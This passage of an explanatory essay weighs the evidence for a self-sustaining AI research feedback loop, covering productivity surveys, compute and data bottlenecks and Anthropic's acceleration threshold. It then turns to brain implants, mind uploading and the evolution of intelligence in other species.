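The 9% is their estimate of the actual figure. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09^16 ≈ 4.

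### How firm the numbers are

Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and small changes to it can reverse the answer. The table changes only their value for the growth of algorithmic efficiency, using estimates they list.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | The main training stage, for the largest models | 18% |
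| 3-fold (their choice) | The main training stage | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All of training | 13% |
| 10-fold | All of training | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, a gain of 9% per point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort may also have grown faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the company knows how large that share was to begin with.

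The 9% is probably too high as an average. It relies on people's impressions of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also treats a gain in staff productivity as an equal gain in research effort, although research also needs experiments. And it pairs one model's survey result with another model's ECI score.

The average may still be too low for the newest models, because it covers more than a year. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the latest points help researchers much more than the early ones, the loop could pass the threshold while the average stays below it.

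### Naam's larger gap

Naam also thinks the loop is too weak to sustain itself, but he sees a much larger gap. He estimates that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger, compared with less than twice as strong on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. On their scale, his range corresponds to a gain of 1.5% to 3% per ECI point, instead of their 9%.

Their formula gives results of that size when we put in less generous numbers:

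| Assumption | Gain per ECI point | How many times stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|
| Staff became 4 times as productive, and research effort rose as much | 9% | 1.7 |
| Staff became twice as productive, and effort rose as much | 4.4% | 3.4 |
| Staff became 1.4 times as productive, and effort rose as much | 2.1% | 7 |
| Staff became 4 times as productive, but their work is a third of research effort | 2.9% | 5 |
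| AI workers account for a tenth of research spending | 1.5% to 3% | 5 to 10 |

The figures of 1.4 and 2 are the ends of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey this year. The figure of one third comes from an estimate that salaries made up about that share of the cost of developing leading models.

The last row doesn't use surveys. Research by Epoch AI from 2023 implies that one ECI point has about the same effect as having 15% to 30% more AI workers. If those workers account for a tenth of research spending, and companies divide their spending sensibly, each point adds 1.5% to 3% to research effort. The tenth is an illustration, because companies don't publish the real share. If AI workers did all the research, each point would add 15% to 30%, which is at or above the threshold.

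So the two gaps can differ this much even if we agree on how the loop works. Most of the range in the table comes from how much we trust the staff surveys and how much of the research we think AI already does.

Naam distrusts benchmarks for a related reason. OpenAI found that its models, working without human help, succeeded 86% of the time on real research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 15 minutes long, and July was no better than the average. METR estimated that Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on three-hour tasks from METR's own set.

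Naam grants that the two sets of tasks aren't alike. OpenAI's staff may also have given harder jobs to better models, which would hide improvement. A model that needs help can still save a lot of time. If a researcher spends ten minutes correcting an AI's work on an eight-hour task, the task counts as a failure of autonomy, even though the AI saved the researcher most of a day. Burtsev makes a similar point about his reproduction number. The loop can pass on most of its gains while people still check the work, and full automation doesn't prevent it from losing most of them if the results fail their tests.

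OpenAI's data are therefore better evidence that AI can't yet run research by itself than that the loop is weak. They may also soon be out of date. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who points out that AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving a famous open problem in about three years. He expects AI to make similar progress in AI research because it also rewards persistence and has many easy discoveries left. The comparison is weaker where research needs judgment, since a computer can check a proof much more easily than it can check a choice of research direction.

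### Earlier estimates of the returns to research

Economists tried to estimate parts of the loop before AI did much research. *Estimating idea production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, surveys the methods. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its estimates and those of Eth and Davidson both imply that past software progress would have slowed with a fixed number of human researchers and no further feedback loop.

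Eth and Davidson are still optimistic about an explosion, because automation would supply that further loop. They compared rates of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with the growth in the number of researchers in each area. Software probably improved faster than the number of researchers grew, which puts r above 1. They concluded that once AI can do all AI research, it might produce much better systems within months, even without more chips.

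Their result depends heavily on measuring research effort by the number of researchers. If efficiency triples in a year when the number of researchers doubles, r is about 1.6. But if the researchers also had many more chips for experiments, so that total research effort tripled, r is only 1. Cunningham and colleagues include chips in research effort, which is one reason their estimate is lower.

More recent work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also points to a lower value. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they found that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of it costs more than the last, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

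In an experiment at METR, AI agents showed diminishing returns when they tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers use for public speed contests. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The evidence is thin because the agents' progress curve comes from a single run on one small model, but it fits the idea that AI quickly makes the easy discoveries and then needs people for the hard ones.

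### Researchers and experiments

If AI supplies a huge number of researchers, they may not have enough computing power to run their experiments. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to the final training of products, and the rest to experiments and other training not used directly in a product. How much the extra researchers would speed up progress depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

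Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace another. Suppose researchers and experiments start out equally important and only the number of researchers grows. The table shows the resulting research effort, starting from 1.

| Number of researchers | Effort if they replace experiments poorly (elasticity 0.5) | Effort if they replace experiments well (elasticity 2) |
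|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times as many | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 times as many | 1.98 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | unlimited |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025) by looking at how the mix of researchers and chips changed with their relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive. The data are poor, and nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If researchers can test ideas on small models, a fixed stock of chips allows more useful experiments as algorithms improve. But if ideas have to work at full scale to be trusted, each experiment takes more computing power as models grow.

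A company could settle much of this by giving randomly chosen teams more people, more chips or both, and comparing their progress. That would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest running the experiment with AI workers instead, or asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

Training the final model may need more computing power too. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had helped large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which capability equals computing power multiplied by either efficiency or computing power, whichever is smaller. With computing power fixed at 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further has no effect.

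But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because companies kept paying for large runs. If the stock of chips were fixed, people or AI systems would have a reason to look for algorithms that work better in small runs, as university laboratories already do. We can't tell from past data how many they would find.

### Data, chips, power and money

Data could also run short. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. If so, a loop that improves only the algorithms will run out of data. In 2024, Ho and colleagues had reached the more hopeful conclusion that most algorithmic progress makes better use of existing data.

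Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) explains how AI can produce some of its own training material. AI can write many mathematical problems, attempt them, and keep only the answers that pass a check. It can also practise in simulated environments that reward success, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. This works best for tasks that a computer can mark. For other work, AI would probably have to learn much more from each example than it does now, which may require a new kind of algorithm.

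Growth in computing power still accounts for a large part of AI progress. If training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, their combined effect grows about 13.5-fold. If computing power stopped growing, algorithms would have to improve about 2.4 times as fast to keep capability growing at the same rate. A shortage of chips or electricity could therefore offset a substantial speed-up from AI.

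Such a shortage isn't visible yet in the world's total computing capacity for AI, which has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch. But local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and developers have cancelled $85 billion worth in three years.

Money may set the tighter limit. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November, filed to sell shares to the public, lists contractual obligations of $895.4 billion. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, so the obligations equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic therefore needs rapid growth to meet them. If revenue tripled each year, as Epoch finds is roughly typical for AI companies, it would reach about $600 billion a year in two years, and the company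 could afford the obligations.

Revenue also creates a feedback loop, because better models earn more money, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in an extended version of their condition but not in the 15% figure. With it, progress could accelerate even if algorithms alone weren't enough. That acceleration would be slower, because data centres take time to build, and it would stop once the size of the economy limited AI spending.

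### Narrow and broad capabilities

The loop also needs only some of the abilities people call intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues call capabilities that help improve AI algorithms "narrow" and those useful across the economy "broad". Only narrow capabilities appear in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. The loop would therefore continue even if an AI kept getting better at speeding up training without getting much better at running a hospital.

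Broad capabilities also accelerate only if enough of each algorithmic gain reaches them. Suppose the combined feedback is 1.2, so that algorithmic efficiency accelerates. If the benefit to broad capabilities shrinks by 0.3% for every 1% gain in efficiency, the feedback for broad capabilities is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, and their growth slows. This could happen if training on easily checked tasks made AI superhuman at optimising code while other work lacked suitable data.

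The division is deliberately simple, and progress could spill over. An AI that is good only at improving benchmark scores might still discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, which would help in almost every field. But Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It could bring breakthroughs in mathematics and software while messier fields advanced slowly. That would be a kind of intelligence explosion, but not obviously a singularity.

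Even narrow capabilities tend to improve unevenly, since AI helps more with some parts of training than with others. If a piece of software already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. The parts that AI doesn't improve limit overall progress.

### What the companies measure

AI companies have the best data, but the figures they publish mostly describe how much AI takes part in research, which is easier to measure than how much it speeds research up. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Naam adds that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks and completed none entirely on its own. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

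The share of work Claude does doesn't translate directly into speed. If Claude did 26% of a project instantly, the rest would still take 74% of the original time, so the project would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with the other tasks, or smaller, if people spend time checking its work.

OpenAI announced on 6 September, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks needed human intervention, so the name is fair if an intern is someone who needs regular supervision. OpenAI's next target is an automated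 AI researcher by March 2028.

Surveys of staff come closer to measuring speed, but people judge their own productivity badly. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey in it provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and how the company had framed the questions. METR also criticised the report for overlooking that AI might greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

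By October, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model were saying in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, the doubling would put the loop above the 15% threshold if the newer model scored less than about five ECI points higher than Mythos 5. But METR considers the polls very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because employees put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

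### Anthropic's twofold threshold

According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's safety policy sets two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automating research caused the increase, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

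A report that Anthropic published in August said AI had markedly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up could plausibly have passed two. METR, which read the private version, calculated from one of the main indicators that progress had sped up 1.97-fold. The public wording was accurate for that indicator, but readers could easily have imagined a much lower number.

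The company's next statements suggested a figure closer to two. In early November, it warned investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later, METR released its assessment of the company's internal data, the source of the 1.9 figure for benchmark scores. After 11 weeks of access, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. It found that people were still running the research and using AI mostly as an assistant.

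Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. The central estimate supports her, but the range extends well below two. Published estimates have also risen partly because of what they include. Mowshowitz lists at least 1.5 from Claude Opus 5.5's documentation, 1.7 from Haiku 5.5's, and 1.9 from METR's benchmark analysis. METR said its figure was higher than 1.7 because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The increase surprised some careful observers, including the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

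METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But it said that it had little confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the reasoning, so the public can't examine it. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have given other developers a roadmap. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he promises a report with the company's own analysis.

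*Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, mentions critics with a different objection, who think that fast-growing spending on computing power explains Anthropic's gains. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. That answers part of the objection, but companies also use computing power to run experiments and AI workers, and spending on those may have grown faster.

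Even a confirmed doubling wouldn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. AI could double the speed of research once, and then progress would slow again as ideas got harder to find. Anthropic also kept adding chips, so nobody has observed the loop with the inputs held fixed. Cotra writes in her subtitle that the simplest extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds". Cunningham and colleagues' condition tests whether it compounds, but we can't tell from METR's twofold figure without an estimate of how quickly research is getting harder.

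### The warning by Hinton and others

In September, Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and other researchers published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that the researchers see evidence of AI taking over a sizable share of engineering and more of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI. In one of their scenarios, a year's worth of progress takes only weeks. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers, a single developer could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers.

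According to Olson, the paper calls an explosion far from certain and names several things that could prevent it, including limited computing power, difficulties with automation, diminishing returns and slow training runs. It doesn't claim that an explosion has begun. It mainly argues for preparation, because governments would have little time to respond if one started. It asks for mandatory reporting of incidents, independent evaluators and ways to pause some AI work.

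The argument for preparing doesn't require a high probability. The joint authorship shows that people inside the leading companies take the possibility seriously, but it isn't a new measurement of the loop. METR estimated a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, while a year's progress in four weeks would be a 13-fold speed-up. Millions of AI researchers might achieve a 13-fold speed-up if they could replace most experiments with better thinking. If they replaced experiments as poorly as in the less favourable column of the earlier table, and the number of chips stayed fixed, they would at most double research effort.

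## Merging humans with machines

Kurzweil expects people to improve along with the machines in the feedback loop, not just supervise them. In an interview with WNYC Studios, he said that "human/machine civilization" would be a billion times more intelligent by 2045, with most of that intelligence outside our biology. By 2024 he had lowered the multiplier to a million. In a TED talk quoted by NAB Amplify, he predicted that nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, would make this possible by connecting our brains to the cloud in the 2030s. He told Science Friday that he was sticking with 2045, though according to a review in Nautilus, his new book gives only "some time in the 2040s".

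The later figure of a million may be consistent with the earlier billion, because the billion describes a civilization and the million seems to describe a person, though neither figure has a unit. Kurzweil also told Noema that his smartphone already multiplies his intelligence "thousands fold". If so, people have already had most of the first thousandfold increase without human affairs changing beyond recognition, and it isn't clear why the next thousandfold increase should be different.

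Human intelligence could be increased in three ways: an implant could connect the brain to a computer, a computer could run a copy of the brain, or medicine could improve the brain itself. Kurzweil relies mostly on implants.

### Brain-computer interfaces

Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded in 2016, makes the best-known implant. A surgical robot inserts flexible threads of electrodes into the brain, and software turns the activity of nearby neurons into computer commands. The company first implanted the device in a patient in January 2024. In November 2026 it announced that US regulators had approved its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that there had been more than 30 participants by then and that the implant is still experimental.

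Engineers measure these devices in bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. According to the company's own figures in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), able-bodied people using a mouse average 8 to 10 bits per second. Several participants have reached that range, and one exceeded 10 in his first week. Participants have also typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. A device that doesn't need surgery reached less than 0.5 bits per second in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*. A mouse scored about 5 to 6 in that study, so rates from different tests aren't strictly comparable.

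These are remarkable results for people who can't move their hands, but they only bring the participants up to about the level of someone using a computer mouse. Musk wants to go much further. He says people have "a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow for communicating with a computer, and he hopes a faster connection will let us live in symbiosis with AI.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), two neuroscientists at Caltech, think the fingers aren't what limits the speed of human output. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, they estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second whatever the task. They count only choices that affect the result, so hitting a key slightly harder doesn't count because it doesn't change the text. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries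 only about one bit.

Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded, to measure how fast they take in information without counting the time their fingers need. One champion inspected the cube for 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a deck of cards managed about 18 bits per second. The light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second, but the brain discards nearly all of it. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through a brain implant at about 10 bits per second, and that he could use a telephone instead.

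Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate of 10 bits per second leaves out the unconscious signals we use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher" rate. Paradromics, which makes brain implants, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second if 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions and change ten times a second. That calculation assumes every joint can jump to any position at any moment, which is like assuming that a typist hits random keys. Real movement is smoother, so the true figure is lower, though it could still be well above 10. Sauerbrei accepts the 10-bit estimate for conscious tasks, which matter most here because they are the ones people are most likely to want an AI's help with.

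Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits per second also varies by task. Their table lists reading at 28 to 45 bits per second and speech at 39, partly because the result depends on how much of a language we treat as predictable. Even if the estimate were off by a factor of five, that would hardly matter to a forecast of a millionfold increase.

A more serious objection is that thought itself might run faster than the measured rates, since every measurement comes from a person with an ordinary body doing an ordinary task. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, treats this as an open question but doubts that more electrodes would bring proportional gains. An implant that reads more of the brain also picks up words the person considered and rejected, and someone has to take the time to choose which ones to send. Writing to the brain is also difficult. Copying a pianist's brain activity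 into somebody else wouldn't make them a pianist, because her skill depends on the size of her hands and years of correcting her own errors.

A person limited to ten bits per second can still direct a great deal of work if each choice achieves enough. Ten bits can pick one of 1,024 options, and each option could set a team of AI workers going for a month. This helps people who use AI, but it weakens the case for an implant, since a keyboard can already carry ten bits per second.

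Kurzweil could reply that the devices would do more than speed up input. He told Fortune (2013) that they would extend the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, beyond its 300 million or so "pattern recognizers". Such an extension would have to work with the brain as closely as the brain's own parts work together. The two halves of the brain communicate through about 200 million nerve fibres, and Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes. Matching the number of fibres by 2045 would take almost 18 doublings, or one every 13 months from 2026. According to the Allen Institute, scientists can record about 100 times as many neurons at once in small animals as they could 25 years ago, which is a doubling every 3.8 years. At that pace, the number of electrodes would reach 200 million in the 2090s.

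This comparison is rough, because some people are born without the fibres and live fairly normal lives, so a useful extension might need far fewer connections. But nobody has put thinking nanobots into a human brain, and the 2026 trials don't test them.

### Mind uploading

Uploading would avoid the slow connection by moving the whole mind into the computer. Researchers would map a brain, measure how its cells behave, and build a working model of it, called an emulation. The table shows how much of each animal's brain researchers have mapped down to individual connections, with figures from *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

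| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume (mm³) | Largest map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | 0.002 | Whole nervous system |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | 0.04 | Whole brain |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–460 | 1 mm³ |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million | About 1 mm³ |

The largest complete map, released in September 2026, covers the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). It contains just over 166,000 neurons, about 550 times as many as the first worm map, from 1986, so the record has doubled every 4.4 years on average. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as the fly. Mapping one by 2045 would require the record to double every year. At the historical rate, it would take until about 2110.

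Costs look more encouraging. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the price of mapping one neuron falling from about $16,000 in 1986 to a projected $1 in 2030, which would put a human brain at around $86 billion. But most mapping so far has been of tiny animals, and a human brain has about 50 times as much tissue per neuron as a fly's. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that a mouse brain would need $200–300 million of imaging and another $7–21 billion of human proofreading, or at least $100 per neuron. AI has since become much better at proofreading, so the price could fall quickly.

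Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale simulation needs about 10¹⁹ calculations per second. This is a thousand times Kurzweil's figure for the brain, but the largest data centres can already supply it. They consider data the main shortage. A wiring map doesn't show how strongly each cell responds or how its chemistry changes. Nobody has yet recorded the activity of at least 95% of the neurons in any animal's brain, even a worm's.

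Programmers have already used the fly map to play the video game *Doom*. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* explains that one of them fed the game's images to a simulation of the network and turned the activity of certain cells into moving and shooting. He chose which cells controlled which actions, so the simulation could play the game without being a copy of the fly.

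Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and science writer, rejects the idea behind uploading in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. He argues that the brain is not a computer running the mind as software, so there is no program to extract and run elsewhere. This is a strong objection to treating minds as files, but a weaker one to emulation, which would imitate the biology instead of extracting a program. Still, if Becker is right about how closely minds depend on living bodies, an emulation may have to include hormones, the gut and much else, which would increase the amount to be measured.

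Even a perfect copy of a human mind would be only as intelligent as the original, so growth would have to come from running it faster or making many copies. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson suggested that an economy of uploaded workers might double about every month.

### Improving the brain itself

Hanson is more doubtful about making individual people smarter. He thinks the easy methods will run out, and each improvement after that will be harder than the last.

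The evidence so far fits his view. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials of "smart drugs" in healthy adults. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved test performance by about a fifth of a standard deviation, equivalent to 3 points on an IQ scale, and modafinil by about an eighth, equivalent to 2 points. Education has a larger effect. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob's 2018 analysis of more than 600,000 people found that an extra year of schooling raises IQ by 1 to 5 points. But students can spend only so many years at school, and most rich countries have already made the largest gains.

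Genetic selection could go further. Parents who use IVF could choose the embryo with the best genetic score for intelligence. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that doing this with the scores available in 2019 would gain about 2.5 IQ points. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated that, if the scores predicted intelligence almost perfectly, parents might gain 11.5 points by choosing the best of 10 embryos, 18.8 from the best of 100 and 24.3 from the best of 1,000. Each tenfold increase in embryos adds less than the one before, as Hanson expects.

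They also considered a way around this, in which scientists would grow eggs and sperm from the chosen embryo's cells and select again, repeating the process for many generations in a laboratory dish. This might produce people more intelligent than anyone alive, but the technique is still experimental in humans. Even if it worked next year, the first children would be about 17 in 2045.

### What IQ scores show about the baseline

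Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries over the twentieth century, without any merging of humans with machines. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after the political scientist James Flynn. Scores later fell in some countries, including Norway, Denmark and Finland. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) studied Norwegian conscripts and found that scores rose among men born up to the mid-1970s and fell among those born later. They found both trends among brothers in the same families, so the cause was probably environmental, such as schooling, rather than a change in which families had more children.

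IQ scores rose by a steady three points a decade, which is linear growth rather than acceleration, and the rise slowed in many countries before it reversed. It is also doubtful that the rise reflected general intelligence. Taken at face value, it implies that the average person in 1900 had an IQ of about 70 by modern standards, low enough to suggest a disability. Scores rose most on abstract puzzles and much less on vocabulary and arithmetic, so people may mainly have become better at the kind of thinking that earns high test scores.

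The reversal doesn't show that people are getting stupider in general either, for the same reason. Technology kept advancing through both trends, which suggests that progress depends more on what people share and build than on small changes in the average score.

### Which part does the growing?

Merging would add something new to the argument for a singularity if it created its own feedback loop, in which enhanced people design better enhancements. Biological enhancement has such a loop, but with embryo selection each cycle takes a human generation. Implants are faster, but still slow compared with software. Neuralink took eight years to reach its first patient and almost three more to get approval for a pivotal trial, while AI companies release several new models a year.

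Nearly all the growth in a merged person's intelligence would therefore come from the machine. Suppose we could measure intelligence, and the biological and machine parts both start at 1. If the biological part stays the same while the machine part doubles every year, the total after 20 years is about a million, and the brain supplies about a millionth of it. Even if the two parts multiply instead of adding up, their product grows exactly as fast as the machine part, because the biological part stays the same. Kurzweil makes much the same point when he says that the non-biological part will predominate.

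The brain could also slow the machine down. If a person has to approve every step, the pair can't go much faster than the person, and a machine that can work without approval doesn't need the person to improve. Musk's hope for symbiosis isn't a reason to expect faster growth, though it may still be a good reason to want an implant, since people might keep more control that way.

Proponents reply that people who use AI are already merging with it, even without implants. Kurzweil told Fortune that phones are "very literally brain extenders", even though they aren't physically connected. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the best case for this in 1998, when they imagined a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything down in a notebook and consults it as readily as other people consult their memories. They argued that if the notebook functions as his memory, it is part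 of his mind, even though it is outside his skull.

"The Extended Mind" may be right that a notebook can be part of a person's mind, but then people have been merging with their tools since the invention of writing, and the forecast of a merger in the 2030s predicts nothing new. For it to be a prediction, proponents need to say how merging would differ from using a very good tool. Doing worse without AI wouldn't show that a person had merged with it, because a taxi driver also does worse without a car.

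A better test of merging would compare how an AI working alone, people using that AI through a keyboard, and people connected to it by an implant perform on the same problems, and would repeat the comparison with each new model. If people are merging with AI, those working with it should outperform the AI alone by a margin that stays the same or grows as the AI improves. If the AI is an ordinary tool, the person's contribution should shrink as the AI improves, until it does as well alone. If the implant matters, its users should also outperform the people using keyboards.

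Nobody has fully tested merging humans with machines, but results from simpler tests don't favour it. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. Similarly, strong chess players using a program could beat programs playing alone for some years after Deep Blue's victory, but the players had less and less to add as the programs improved.

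## Looking for comparable growth of intelligence elsewhere

Machines have been improving for less than a century, a short record from which to infer a general tendency. Evolution has been running for about four billion years, and our galaxy contains about 300 billion stars, so if intelligence tends to grow wherever it can, it should have done so more than once. We can look for other cases among animals and around other stars.

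### Other lineages on Earth

Frank Drake, who ran the first radio search for alien civilizations in 1960, thought the fossil record showed brains steadily improving in all kinds of animals. The astronomer Carl Sagan agreed, arguing that it is better to be smart than stupid, other things being equal. The biologist Ernst Mayr replied that most life has managed without intelligence. He thought only our phylum had produced it, out of more than 28 such main divisions of the animal kingdom, and he considered the octopus's phylum a doubtful second.

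Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, agrees with Mayr. He calls the opposing view the Planet of the Apes Hypothesis, after the film in which apes learn to talk and farm once human civilization collapses. He argues that if evolution had an "intelligence niche" waiting to be filled, species that evolved on isolated continents should have filled it independently, but none has.

Australia has been an island for more than 30 million years, and Madagascar and New Zealand for roughly 80 million. South America was also an island until about three million years ago. Species that evolve in isolation sometimes develop the same traits as species elsewhere. South America, for example, had its own sabre-toothed predators, which were more closely related to marsupials than to cats. Monkeys reached South America more than 30 million years ago, and some of their descendants crack nuts with stones,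 but none developed a civilization.

Four landmasses are a small sample, though. If each had a 50% chance of producing a species like ours, there would be about a 6% chance that none of them did. If each had a 20% chance, that figure would be 41%. The isolated continents count against the claim that human-like intelligence is almost bound to evolve, but they don't show that it is extremely rare.

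Drake's evidence came mainly from a chart by Harry Jerison, who measured fossil skulls. It plots the encephalization quotient (EQ), an animal's brain size divided by the size expected for its body weight. The average living mammal has an EQ of 1, and humans have an EQ of about 8. On the chart, the EQ of the lineage leading to humans rises for 200 million years. Lineweaver objects that we chose to measure brains because ours are extreme. A chart of nose length would show a similar rise towards the elephant, because the species with the most of any trait must have had ancestors with less of it. When he leaves out the human lineage, most of the others on Jerison's chart stay level.

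Newer data broadly support him. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, found a trend towards larger relative brain size in only three orders of mammals: primates, rodents and carnivores.

EQ rose in toothed whales and fell in baleen whales. According to *Genetic basis of brain size evolution in cetaceans*, toothed whales have an average EQ of 3.1, and some dolphins reach 4 to 5. Baleen whales average 0.21, because their bodies grew much faster than their brains. Part of the rise in toothed whales came from smaller bodies. *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* explains that their bodies shrank substantially early on, while their brains grew more moderately. On a common version of the EQ formula, halving an animal's body mass raises its EQ by 59% even if its brain stays the same size.

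Apes are the closest comparison because they share nearly all of our evolutionary history. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* puts the brains of the earliest hominins, our lineage after it split from the chimpanzees', at around 350 ml. That is slightly smaller than those of today's great apes. Over about seven million years, hominin brains grew roughly fourfold, while ape brains probably grew only a little.

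### Crows and octopuses

The best reply to Lineweaver is that evolution has produced clever animals several times from very different starting points. Crows make tools, and parrots evolved a brain circuit similar to one in primates, although the last common ancestor of birds and humans lived about 310 million years ago. Octopuses are clever too, and the last ancestor we share with them lived about 600 million years ago. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) cites tool use in crows and other animals as a reason to doubt that human intelligence was an improbable step.

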